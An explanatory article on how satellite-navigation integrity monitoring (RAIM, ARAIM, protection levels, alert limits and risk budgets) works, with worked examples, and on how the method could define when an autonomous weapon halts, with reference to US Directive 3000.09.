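# Satellite navigation integrity monitoring as a model for halting weapons

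## What integrity means in navigation, and what it would mean for a weapon to halt

In satellite navigation, integrity is the trust a user can place in a position, including the system's ability to warn in time when the position should not be used. Civil aviation defined the idea precisely. A pilot descending through cloud cannot check the receiver by looking out of the window, so aviation authorities require more than good average accuracy. They set the largest error the operation can tolerate, the highest acceptable probability of a larger error without a warning, and the number of seconds within which the warning must arrive.

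Designers of weapons with autonomous functions face a similar problem. Such a weapon acts on estimates of its own position and of what is in front of its sensors. These estimates are sometimes wrong, and at times the weapon should stop. Whether the aviation method can help determine when to stop depends on what it measures.

### Position from ranges

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time of transmission and data from which a receiver can compute where the satellite was at that time. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three such spheres meet in two points, only one of which is normally near the Earth, so three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, but it has a cheap quartz one. Light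 travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in the receiver's clock makes every distance about 300 metres too long or too short.

The remedy is to treat the clock error as a fourth unknown. The measurement for satellite *i*, which engineers call a pseudorange because the clock error contaminates it, is

ρᵢ = dᵢ(x, y, z) + c·b + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the true distance from the satellite to the receiver at position (x, y, z), c is the speed of light, b is the receiver's clock error, and eᵢ covers all other errors, such as those from the satellite's own clock and orbit, atmospheric delays, reflections from buildings, and receiver noise. Solving for the four unknowns x, y, z and b takes four equations, and therefore four satellites. With only four, there is no spare equation to check the result. If one satellite's clock has drifted, the equations will still fit some position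 exactly, but that position will be wrong and nothing in the measurements will reveal the error.

A fifth satellite makes it possible to check the position, because five equations in four unknowns rarely fit exactly, and the size of the misfit gives information about the errors. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* illustrates this with the simplest case, in which one unknown position on a line is measured twice, each time with random noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose the readings are 0 and 10. The best estimate is their average, 5, but nobody should trust it. When both measurements are healthy, their difference divided by √2 follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Here it is about 7, which noise alone would practically never produce. At least one reading is faulty, but two readings are not enough to tell which. With real satellites and good geometry, five are enough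 to detect a single fault, and six are enough to identify the faulty satellite and exclude it.

A check that compares redundant readings can detect only disagreement between them, so it misses errors that affect them equally. In the same toy case, if one fault shifts both readings by ten, their difference doesn't change and the check passes.

### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

Accuracy is how close positions are to the truth most of the time, and aviation usually states it as a bound that 95 per cent of errors fall within. Integrity concerns the remaining errors. *Advanced RAIM* lists the two as separate requirements. When satellite signals guide an aircraft's approach down to 200 feet, the 95 per cent bound on vertical error is 4 metres, while the vertical alert limit, the largest vertical error the operation can tolerate, is 35 metres.

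Suppose a receiver guides 10,000 such approaches, and its vertical error stays under 2 metres on 9,990 of them. On the other ten, a satellite clock fault makes the indicated height wrong by 60 metres while the aircraft is close to the ground, and no warning appears. This receiver is still excellent by the accuracy standard. A second receiver is typically off by 3 metres, but it reliably warns the crew within seconds whenever the error exceeds 35 metres. A sensible airline would choose the second receiver because it has integrity, even though it is less accurate.

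The first receiver produced hazardously misleading information on those ten approaches, meaning its output was wrong by more than the permitted amount and it gave no timely warning. The integrity risk is the probability of this happening in one operation. A warning that comes after the permitted delay, called the time-to-alert, counts as no warning.

Integrity alone is easy to achieve. A receiver that flagged every position as unusable would never mislead anyone, but it would be useless for flying. Designers must therefore also provide continuity and availability. Continuity is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation lasts until its end. A false alarm halfway down an approach breaks continuity. Availability is the share of time in which the system may be used for the operation. Improving one property can worsen another. For example, a lower threshold on the misfit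 between measurements detects smaller faults, but ordinary noise also exceeds it more often.

A weapon that never engages will never engage the wrong target. So, as in navigation, a manufacturer's figure for how rarely a weapon fails to halt when it should is of little use without a second figure for how often it halts unnecessarily.

### Comparing error, protection level and alert limit

A receiver in flight cannot measure its true error, so it computes a protection level, a bound that the true error has only a stated small probability of exceeding without a warning. The crew may use the position only if the protection level is below the alert limit.

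Engineers can test afterwards whether such bounds hold. They set up a receiver at a surveyed point, where they know the truth, and plot each moment's true error against the protection level that the receiver computed for it. The plot is known as the Stanford diagram, after the university whose researchers used it to evaluate satellite navigation for aircraft. Three quantities can stand in six orders. With an alert limit of 35 metres they look like this (the other figures are invented):

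| True error | Protection level | May the crew use the position? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 m | Yes | Normal operation |
| 25 m | 20 m | Yes | Misleading, but the operation can tolerate the error |
| 50 m | 20 m | Yes | Hazardously misleading information |
| 5 m | 45 m | No | A good position goes unused |
| 40 m | 45 m | No | A bad position goes unused, as it should |
| 60 m | 45 m | No | The bound has failed, but the crew has its warning |

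The dangerous case is the one with a true error of 50 metres and a protection level of 20 metres, because the error is large and the crew is still permitted to proceed. The 60-metre error is larger but less dangerous, since the crew has already stopped relying on the position. The 25-metre error harms nobody, but it exceeds its protection level of 20 metres. If that happens more often than the stated probability allows, the error model behind the protection level is wrong.

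*Advanced RAIM* points out an advantage of protection levels: the receiver need not hold the alert limit, which varies with the operation. That division of labour would suit a weapon well. The device would compute how large its error might be, and a commander would decide how much error the mission allows, with a tight limit beside a hospital and a looser one in open desert. Drawing the diagram, however, requires an independent source of truth. A survey marker is enough for position, but for the statement "this object is a tank", somebody has to establish what the object really was.

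### From RAIM to Advanced RAIM

In the early Global Positioning System, ground controllers could take many minutes or longer to flag a failed satellite, so aircraft got no quick warning. In the late 1980s engineers worked out how a receiver could check for faults itself by comparing redundant satellite measurements, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. It needs no help from the ground during flight. The aviation versions described in *Advanced RAIM* use a single GPS frequency, give only horizontal guidance, and protect against only one faulty satellite at a time.

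The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration brought into service in 2003, moved the monitoring to the ground. Reference stations at surveyed points across North America measure the errors directly. Master stations turn the measurements into corrections and error bounds, and geostationary satellites broadcast both to aircraft, along with any warnings. This made vertical guidance possible in the region the stations cover.

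Advanced RAIM, which researchers have been developing since about 2010, returns much of the integrity monitoring to the receiver. Its goal is vertical guidance anywhere in the world. It uses several constellations, such as Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou, and a second frequency that lets the receiver remove the delay caused by the ionosphere. With up to thirty satellites in view, it is hard to justify assuming that only one can be faulty, so the method allows for simultaneous faults. The ground system only has to supply an Integrity Support Message, which gives the receiver the probability that a given satellite, or a whole constellation, is faulty.

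Weapons would probably have to follow the RAIM approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, their appeal lies in operations where communications are poor or absent. No ground network can send a warning in those conditions, so the weapon would have to rely on its own redundancy and on fault probabilities set in advance. Aviation gets those probabilities from satellite operators, who have long service records and every reason to cooperate, but an enemy has neither.

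### What it means for a weapon to halt

A halt trigger is a preset condition on which a weapon stops, suspends or hands back an engagement. Somebody chooses the condition before the engagement starts and the weapon's own systems evaluate it, unlike when an operator watches a screen and calls off an attack. A designer has to specify the quantity to monitor, the value at which the trigger fires, the action that follows and the time allowed for that action. The first two are exact in an aircraft receiver's integrity alert, which fires when the protection level exceeds the alert limit. The action is easier in aviation because the crew can usually climb away and try again, while a munition already in the air has to come down somewhere.

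American policy contains a halt requirement, although not under that name. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the timeframe, geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints that commanders and operators intend. A system unable to do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The rule covers autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, including some "fire and forget" missiles that home in on a target a person has chosen. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

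Compared with the aviation scheme, this rule is half of an integrity requirement. Its constraints serve as alert limits, but it does not specify how the weapon is to determine that it is "unable", how often it may fail to detect this, or how quickly it must react. The Department of Defense has its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the drafters evidently expected the numbers to come from outside the halt rule.

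The geographic constraint shows why the omission matters. Suppose a weapon may operate only inside a marked area, and its computed position is 200 metres within the boundary. A simple trigger that compares this position with the boundary lets the weapon continue. If the position is wrong by 300 metres, the weapon may be outside the area, but the trigger will not halt it because it relies on the wrong position. A trigger on the aviation pattern would compare the 200 metres with the protection level, which gives "unable to do so" a meaning that engineers can test. The engagement would continue if the protection level were 50 metres, but at 250 metres the weapon would halt because the system could no longer establish that it was inside the area.

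The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are uses of force that damage persons or objects the human operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. This is a broader notion than hazardously misleading information. The 2012 version of the directive, as summarised at the time in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, listed human error, software faults, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes. The notion is also narrower than it looks, because it depends largely on intention. An operator who deliberately selects an unlawful target and hits it has not obviously caused an unintended engagement.

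These rules may soon change, or may have changed already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public. The department could have issued a revision without releasing it, though the Congressional Research Service notes that it must by law tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days.

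Much of the public argument over the revision is about definitions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the term "autonomous weapon" to cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would rather see an update than a rewrite. Whether the revision keeps the terminate-or-ask rule matters more for halting. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary listing the possibility of termination among the things the directive had secured since 2023, and asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. Congress may settle part of this itself. A Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June. Its provisions stress human judgment, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but it also urges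 the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

However it is worded, a halt rule has to cover quite different kinds of failure. A munition sent against a tank at a crossroads might land forty metres away, on a house. It might hit the crossroads precisely, but after the tank has left and a bus has taken its place. Or it might hit the tank just after the crew has begun to surrender. The weapon should have halted in all three cases, but a monitor that caught one could easily miss the others.

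Where the weapon will strike, what is there, and whether the attacker may lawfully strike it are separate questions. The first is answered in metres, and several sensors can measure it independently, so it is close to the problem that aviation solved. The second is answered with a category, such as tank or bus, and an error between them can't be measured in metres. A protection level of two metres on the point of impact is no evidence about who is there. The third depends on surrender, on civilians nearby and on the target's military value at that moment. Sensors can't detect all of this, and the directive leaves the duty to respect the law of war with the people who authorise, direct and operate the weapon.

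## Protection levels: how a receiver bounds an error it cannot see

In the example from *Advanced RAIM*, readings of 0 and 10 gave an estimate of 5. Their difference, scaled by the expected noise, gave a test statistic t of about 7, a clear sign of a fault. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so subtracting one from the other removes the true position. The receiver can therefore run the check without knowing where it is, but the result carries no information about its position. The true position may be near 10 if the first reading is faulty, near 0 if the second is, or somewhere else if both are.

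When the check raises an alarm, the receiver should stop using the position. The case without an alarm is harder, because the position may still be wrong. Readings of 0 and 3, for example, give a t of 2.1. Noise alone exceeds that about one time in thirty, so a threshold strict enough to reject these readings would cause frequent false alarms, but a fault of two or three units could still be affecting the estimate of 1.5. A protection level bounds how wrong the estimate may be when the check has raised no alarm.

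### Solution separation

*Advanced RAIM* describes a method called solution separation for computing this bound. It starts with a list of fault hypotheses, each of which specifies a set of failed measurements and has a prior probability pₖ, fixed before the operation begins. "Satellite 3 alone" and "satellites 3 and 7 together" are separate entries, so exactly one entry is true at any moment. The hypotheses do not specify the size of a fault, so the same one covers a satellite clock error of five metres or five hundred.

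The receiver then computes one position from all its measurements, with standard deviation s₀. For each hypothesis k, it also computes a position without the suspect measurements. This subset solution uses less data, so its standard deviation sₖ is larger than s₀. If hypothesis k is true, the fault does not affect this solution, however large the fault is. The receiver cannot determine which hypothesis is true, so it keeps all the subset solutions.

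Next it compares each subset solution with the full one. If nothing is faulty, the two differ only by noise, and for an ordinary least-squares position the standard deviation of the difference is √(sₖ² − s₀²). The receiver raises an alarm if any difference exceeds its threshold,

Tₖ = Q⁻¹(P_FA / 2K) · √(sₖ² − s₀²)

Here Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u, and Q⁻¹ is its inverse. P_FA is the permitted false-alert probability, K is the number of fault hypotheses that share it, and the 2 is there because the difference can be positive or negative. The permitted false-alert probability sets the thresholds without regard to how dangerous a fault is, so the protection level must account for any faults that stay below them.

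Suppose there is no alarm and hypothesis k is true. The full solution then lies within Tₖ of the subset solution, and the subset solution differs from the truth only by its own noise. For the full solution to be wrong by more than some distance PL, the subset solution must be wrong by more than PL − Tₖ, which has a probability of at most Q((PL − Tₖ)/sₖ). The unknown size of the fault has dropped out of the calculation, so the bound holds for the worst fault as well as for a mild one. Weighting each hypothesis by its prior and adding the fault-free case gives the equation that defines the protection level:

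2Q(PL/s₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/sₖ) = permitted risk

The sum runs over the K fault hypotheses. The fault-free term has a factor of 2 because noise can push the estimate either way, whereas a given fault pushes it in one direction. A large error in the other direction still has a small chance of occurring. The proof in *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, by Blanch, Walter and colleagues, accounts for this by giving the fault-free term full weight, as if that case had probability 1. The left side shrinks as PL grows, so a receiver can solve for PL by repeatedly halving an interval.

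Real receivers also add an allowance for small constant biases. In a numerical example from Blanch and colleagues, ten satellites from two constellations give 57 fault hypotheses. The standard deviation of the vertical position is 1.47 metres and the protection level is 19.7 metres, more than thirteen times as large.

### Four sensors on a line

A smaller case can be worked by hand. Four independent sensors each measure the same coordinate directly, with a standard deviation of 5 metres and a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵. The false-alert allowance is 10⁻⁵ and the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷.

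The average of all four has a standard deviation of s₀ = 5/√4 = 2.5 metres. There are four single-fault hypotheses, each of which leaves three sensors, so sₖ = 5/√3 = 2.89 metres. The difference between the two solutions has a standard deviation of √(2.89² − 2.5²) = 1.44 metres. Each hypothesis gets a quarter of the false-alert allowance, split between two directions, which makes 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. A normal variable exceeds 4.71 standard deviations with that probability, so Tₖ = 4.71 × 1.44 = 6.80 metres. The equation becomes

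2Q(PL/2.5) + 4 × 10⁻⁵ × Q((PL − 6.80)/2.89) = 10⁻⁷

and its solution is PL = 14.9 metres. To check, the fault-free term at that distance is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the fault term, (14.9 − 6.80)/2.89 is 2.81, Q(2.81) is about 0.0025, and multiplying by 4 × 10⁻⁵ gives 9.8 × 10⁻⁸. The two add up to 10⁻⁷. Almost all the risk at the bound comes from faults, although a fault is present in only one operation out of 25,000. If faults were impossible, the protection level would be 13.3 metres.

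A fault in one sensor shifts the average by a quarter of the fault's size and doesn't affect the subset solution that excludes that sensor. The check therefore catches a fault reliably only when the fault is well above 27 metres, four times the 6.80-metre threshold. A 20-metre fault will usually go undetected, but it shifts the estimate by 5 metres, which the 14.9-metre bound allows for.

This calculation covers a single instant, but aviation sets the permitted risk for a whole operation. *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) divides that risk among the instants at which the user might be misled. A 150-second approach with a six-second warning time has at most 25 such instants. Dividing the permitted risk of 10⁻⁷ by 25, with the false-alert allowance unchanged, would raise the protection level in the four-sensor example to about 17.5 metres.

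### When two sensors can fail at once

The example so far has no hypothesis for two faulty sensors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the omitted faults are. For n independent measurements with the same prior p, the probability of exactly k faults is the binomial C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k measurements out of n. The table applies this formula to the four sensors. Its last column gives the threshold when the fourteen hypotheses for one, two and three faults share the false-alert allowance.

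| Faulty sensors | Combinations | Probability if p = 10⁻⁵ | Probability if p = 10⁻² | sₖ | Tₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻² | 2.89 m | 7.2 m |
| Two | 6 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.54 m | 12.4 m |
| Three | 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.00 m | 21.5 m |
| Four | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | none | none |

A receiver has no subset solution that is immune to a fault it doesn't monitor, so it cannot bound the resulting error and has to assume that every such fault misleads the user. The algorithm therefore subtracts the total probability of unmonitored faults from the permitted risk before it solves for the protection level. At a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵, subtracting 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻⁷ changes the protection level by less than a centimetre.

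At a prior of 10⁻², the probability of double faults alone is nearly 6,000 times the whole budget. If the receiver does not monitor them, none of the budget remains for the faults it does monitor, and no protection level exists. A designer who monitored only single faults and forgot to subtract the probability of unmonitored faults from the budget would still get about 20 metres from the equation, but that figure would not be a valid bound at 10⁻⁷.

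The receiver must therefore monitor for double faults. It must also monitor for triple faults, because their probability, 4 × 10⁻⁶, also exceeds the budget, by a factor of forty. If all four sensors are faulty, there is nothing left to compare them with, so the receiver subtracts the probability of that case, 10⁻⁸, from the budget, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸. The resulting protection level is 31.5 metres, more than double the earlier figure, and triple faults account for nearly all the remaining risk.

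Suppose a weapon relied on these four sensors, with an alert limit of 25 metres. Given the same readings, it would go ahead if its designers had assumed a prior of 10⁻⁵ and halt if they had assumed 10⁻². The halt trigger is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the priors. The table also assumes that the sensors fail independently. Comparing subset solutions would not reveal a common fault that shifts all four sensors by the same amount, because the solutions would still agree.

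Whether a receiver must monitor double faults depends on how likely each single fault is. *Protection Level Formulations for Distance Measuring Equipment (DME)*, by Weaver, Zampieri and Osechas, applies the same binomial to a network of ground beacons from which aircraft measure their distance. With twenty beacons and a fault probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour each, two simultaneous faults have a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the designers can leave double faults out. For twenty satellites with a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ each, Blanch and colleagues' 2012 algorithm monitors 20 single faults and 190 pairs. It leaves larger combinations unmonitored, and their total probability is at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁹.

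Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, tested shorter lists of monitored faults on data from a car in Hong Kong. They gave each satellite a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵ and each constellation 10⁻⁴, with a total budget of 10⁻⁷. A list that covered satellite faults but no constellation faults left a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ unmonitored. This was more than the whole budget, so the list could not support a protection level at any point in the drive. Monitoring each satellite and constellation fault individually was barely enough, because the unmonitored combinations took 88 per cent of the budget on average. Adding pairs of faults to the list reduced that share to about a ten-thousandth.

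### Why a protection level is not a confidence interval

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the four-sensor average would be the estimate plus or minus 4.9 metres. Widening it until the probability of a larger error is 10⁻⁷ gives 13.3 metres, the protection level without faults. The full protection level is only 1.6 metres larger, but it gives a different kind of guarantee from a confidence interval.

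The guarantee limits the probability that the error exceeds the bound without an alarm. If one of the four sensors has a fault of the worst possible size, the calculation allows roughly a one-in-400 chance of an unwarned error beyond 14.9 metres. Multiplying that by the small probability that a fault is present gives the figure of 10⁻⁷. If faults are a hundred times as common as the designers assumed, the guarantee weakens by at least the same factor. An ordinary confidence interval takes the error model as given, so it assigns no probability to a fault, which is a failure of that model.

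A protection level also uses the readings differently from a confidence interval, whose width analysts often estimate from the scatter in the data. In the protection level equation, the size of the bound depends on the thresholds and standard deviations, so an airline can predict it before take-off for a given set of satellites, and a mission planner could do the same for a weapon. The actual differences between solutions decide only whether an alarm sounds, so the planner could not predict whether the check would pass. If an alarm does sound, *Advanced RAIM* suggests treating the protection level as infinite.

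GPS World's *Improving ARAIM* describes the vertical protection level as half the length of a segment that is centred on the true position and contains the indicated position with very high probability. A confidence interval is centred on the estimate instead. The distance between the true and indicated positions is the same under either approach, but the aviation definition makes clear that the receiver bounds its own error. It does not imply that the true position is equally likely to be anywhere within the segment.

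### The residual-based test

Chi-squared RAIM is an older alternative to solution separation. Joerger (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, calls the two approaches the most widely implemented in RAIM. In chi-squared RAIM, the receiver calculates residuals, the differences between each measurement and the value that the estimated position predicts for it. It squares them, scales them by the expected noise and adds them up. If there is no fault, the total follows a chi-squared distribution, so the receiver can test all the measurements together by comparing the total with a single threshold.

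Suppose the four sensors read 2, −3, 4 and 37 metres. Their average is 10, and the residuals are −8, −13, −6 and 27. Dividing each residual by 5, squaring and adding gives 39.9. Noise alone would push this sum above 25.9 only once in 100,000 times, so the test raises an alarm. Solution separation also raises an alarm, because leaving out the last sensor moves the estimate from 10 to 1, a difference of 9 metres, which exceeds the threshold of 6.80. The other three subset solutions each differ from the average by less than 4.4 metres.

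The residual test needs only one calculation, but its result is not in metres. To convert it to a position error, designers have to find the measurement whose fault would move the position furthest for a given rise in the test statistic. Weaver and colleagues describe this "max-slope" method for single faults. Solution separation works directly in metres, which makes several simultaneous faults easier to handle. *Advanced RAIM* reports that, for a single fault and a least-squares position, solution separation also gives the lowest possible integrity risk for a given false-alert rate.

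Blanch and colleagues proved in a 2012 paper that no difference between solutions, measured in its own standard deviations, can exceed the square root of the chi-squared total. In the example, the difference is 6.24 and the square root is 6.32. A receiver short of computing power can therefore run the single residual test instead of dozens of comparisons, but the thresholds are then larger (7.3 metres here instead of 6.8).

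The same algorithm also runs a chi-squared test as a sanity check alongside the solution separation tests. If every subset comparison passes but the residuals are still too large, the fault is probably one that the list of hypotheses doesn't cover, so the receiver marks its protection level as invalid and does not attempt to repair the position. A weapon could use this result directly as a trigger to halt. The trigger would catch some unforeseen errors, provided they make the measurements disagree with each other.

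### Removing the faulty measurement

After an alarm, a receiver may try to continue without the measurements that caused it, which is called exclusion. It searches for a subset of the measurements that passes all the tests on its own. If the readings are 2, −3, 4 and 37, the first three agree well, so the receiver drops the fourth sensor and reports a position of 1.

Noise or a second fault can make a healthy sensor look faulty, so the receiver may exclude it and compute its position using the faulty one. Each possible exclusion is another way to end up with a misleading position, and the probabilities add. The 2022 algorithm by Blanch and colleagues therefore divides the permitted risk among all the exclusions the receiver might make and the case in which it makes none. It must set these shares without using the measurements.

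In the four-sensor example there are five such cases, so each gets 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the shares are equal. After the fourth sensor is excluded, the protection level for the remaining three is 20.8 metres. Even when all four sensors are healthy, the division raises the protection level from 14.9 to 16.3 metres because the receiver has kept the option of excluding one.

The 2012 algorithm dealt with wrong exclusion differently, by setting aside each remaining sensor in turn and checking whether the excluded one still looked faulty. When the receiver sets aside the first sensor, in case that is the faulty one, the average of the other three is 12.7 metres, but without the fourth it falls to 0.5 metres. The difference of 12.2 metres exceeds this test's threshold of 9.0 metres, so the fourth sensor still looks faulty. The same holds when the receiver sets aside the second or the third. If one of these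 tests had failed, the receiver would have treated the sensor it had set aside as possibly faulty, raised that sensor's prior probability of a fault and reported a larger bound.

For a weapon, the decision to allow exclusion would affect how readily it halts. If the designer forbids exclusion, the weapon has the tighter bound of 14.9 metres but halts at the first alarm. Permitting exclusion could let the weapon continue its mission after one sensor fails, but it loosens the bound in every engagement. With an alert limit of 16 metres, that looser bound would prevent the weapon from engaging at all.

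### Errors with heavy tails

The calculations so far assume that healthy measurements have normally distributed errors. Real satellite errors are large more often than a normal curve with the same standard deviation predicts. Engineers usually substitute a wider normal curve that covers these heavy tails. This is safe but more conservative than necessary, because the wider curve also exaggerates ordinary errors.

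Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Jackknife ARAIM*, fit a tighter, non-normal bound to three years of orbit and clock data from GPS and Galileo satellites. Their test, known in statistics as the jackknife, leaves out one measurement, predicts it from the others and compares the two. In the four-sensor example, the other three sensors predict 1 metre for the one that reads 37, a difference of 36 metres. Each sensor has a weight of one quarter in the average, and a quarter of 36 is the 9 metres found by solution separation. Yan and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in general. Both can also handle non-normal errors. The jackknife is faster. For a single fault it tests one number where solution separation tests three coordinates, and with GPS alone it cut the median computing time by 59 per cent.

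They simulated a day of satellite positions at 288 places around the world, at ten-minute intervals, with a vertical alert limit of 35 metres. With GPS alone, the conventional method was usable in about 86 per cent of cases and the new one in nearly 95 per cent. Adding Galileo made the conventional method usable in only 54 per cent of cases, even though more satellites provide more redundancy, because Galileo's errors had such heavy tails that the normal model's covering curve became very wide. The new method, with its non-normal model, was still usable in more than 92 per cent.

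The improvement comes from the error model, since the jackknife gave the same results as solution separation when Yan and colleagues ran it with normal curves. Their method still falls short of aviation requirements. With GPS and Galileo together, it covers less than 4 per cent of the Earth if the service must be available 99.5 per cent of the time. Earlier studies had found that the two constellations would serve the whole world. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the errors those studies assumed, which were smaller than the ones they measured. With two constellations the method must also check pairs of faults, and its speed advantage nearly disappears. The median calculation took 60 seconds on a laptop, but a pilot on such an approach must be warned within six seconds.

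### City streets

An aircraft normally has a clear view of the sky, but in a city, buildings block some satellites and reflect the signals of others, often several at once. Hu and colleagues tried to compute protection levels there by combining satellite measurements with an inertial unit, a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that tracks motion between satellite fixes. Their estimator processes the last 15 seconds of data together. They then apply the solution separation equation to the latest satellite measurements, allowing 2 metres for a constant bias in each.

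The tests of the method used recordings from two drives in Hong Kong, the second from an existing dataset, and compared the results with a much more accurate reference system. On a 22-kilometre road route, the receiver produced a valid protection level at 1,310 of 1,311 moments, and the true error never exceeded it. The second route ran for 4.5 kilometres through a dense district where buildings hid nearly 70 per cent of the sky. Of the 35 or 36 satellites above the horizon mask, the estimator could use fewer than 12 on average. The bound again held at all 1,241 moments when one was available, even though the horizontal error reached 56 metres.

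The bound could hold without the position being usable. With a horizontal alert limit of 15 metres, the position was usable 88 per cent of the time on the road route and 21 per cent in the dense district. A conventional satellite-only check, which used a somewhat different risk model, was never usable on either route. A weapon that applied the 15-metre limit in the dense district would have halted about four times out of five. In most of those cases the actual error may well have been tolerable, but the weapon could not have verified that.

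The researchers also injected artificial faults into the road data. In the most instructive case, a pair of errors passed the earlier screening and reached 97 per cent of the alarm threshold, so no alarm sounded. The horizontal error was 9.6 metres, within the protection level of 14.1 metres. The equation includes Tₖ to cover undetected errors like these.

Another result from the road route is less reassuring. In 79 per cent of cases, the horizontal error was more than three times the estimator's computed standard deviation, where a normal model would predict 0.27 per cent. The position was off by about 7 metres to the north for almost the whole drive, probably because of atmospheric delay that the standard correction had not removed. A bound computed from the standard deviation alone fell short of the error at one moment, by 2 centimetres, which is within the uncertainty of the reference.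 The full protection level exceeded the error by 44 centimetres at that moment. It held despite a badly wrong error model, largely because it included allowances whose size the researchers had chosen in advance.

The 2,551 successes in a row also provide little evidence about a probability of 10⁻⁷. An error that lasts for minutes affects hundreds of successive readings, and Hu and colleagues calculate that each route supplied only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the direction. With so few, a true failure rate of at least 7 per cent would still be compatible with a perfect record. They therefore describe the result as a consistency check and do not claim to have validated the integrity budget.

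Their method has one gap that would matter particularly for a weapon, which is likely to combine satellite and inertial navigation in a similar way. Solution separation relies on a subset solution unaffected by the fault. But if a satellite went wrong ten seconds ago, its earlier measurements have already influenced the estimate, and leaving out only the latest one does not remove their effect. The subset solution is then partly contaminated, the difference between the solutions is too small, and the alarm may come late or not at all. The bound held in the one test with a slowly growing fault, but Hu and colleagues say that a single test doesn't establish protection in general.

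## Alert limits and risk budgets: where the numbers come from

A receiver cannot compute a protection level until somebody has chosen a permitted risk, and the crew cannot act on it until somebody has chosen an alert limit. For civil flying, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, makes both choices. It publishes them in *Annex 10*, its standard for navigation aids. These are the values in the edition as amended to 2020:

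| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Permitted integrity risk | Permitted continuity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route, over oceans or in sparse traffic | 7.4 km | none | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| En-route, continental | 3.7 km | none | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| En-route and near airports | 1.85 km | none | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
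| Non-precision approach (no vertical guidance) | 556 m | none | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance, level I | 40 m | 50 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, level II | 40 m | 20 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
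| LPV-200 | 40 m | 35 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

ICAO's table has no row for LPV-200, the satellite-guided approach down to 200 feet. The LPV-200 values here are those for Category I, with the vertical alert limit set at 35 metres, the LPV-200 figure in the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015).

The horizontal alert limit shrinks by a factor of 185 from oceanic flight to runway approach, while the permitted integrity risk hardly changes. The limit depends on what the aircraft might hit, whereas the permitted risk depends on how bad an unwarned error would be.

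### Deriving the alert limits

The two ends of the Category I range come from different arguments, but both start from the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft to runways with radio beams. The 10-metre limit reflects how far a fault could shift the ILS glide path without triggering its monitors, at the usual decision altitude of 60 metres above the runway threshold. A satellite system that meets this limit is no worse than ILS under a fault, so its designers do not need to study further how its errors are distributed.

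The 35-metre limit comes from obstacle clearance. ICAO's experts assumed a constant, undetected vertical error of 35 metres and checked whether the aircraft would still clear the obstacles around the airport during the approach and after a missed approach. They found that it would, provided that the crew takes the decision altitude from a barometric altimeter, which doesn't depend on satellites. On a three-degree glide path, a 35-metre error shifts the point where the aircraft reaches that altitude by about 670 metres, later if the aircraft is too high and earlier if it is too low.

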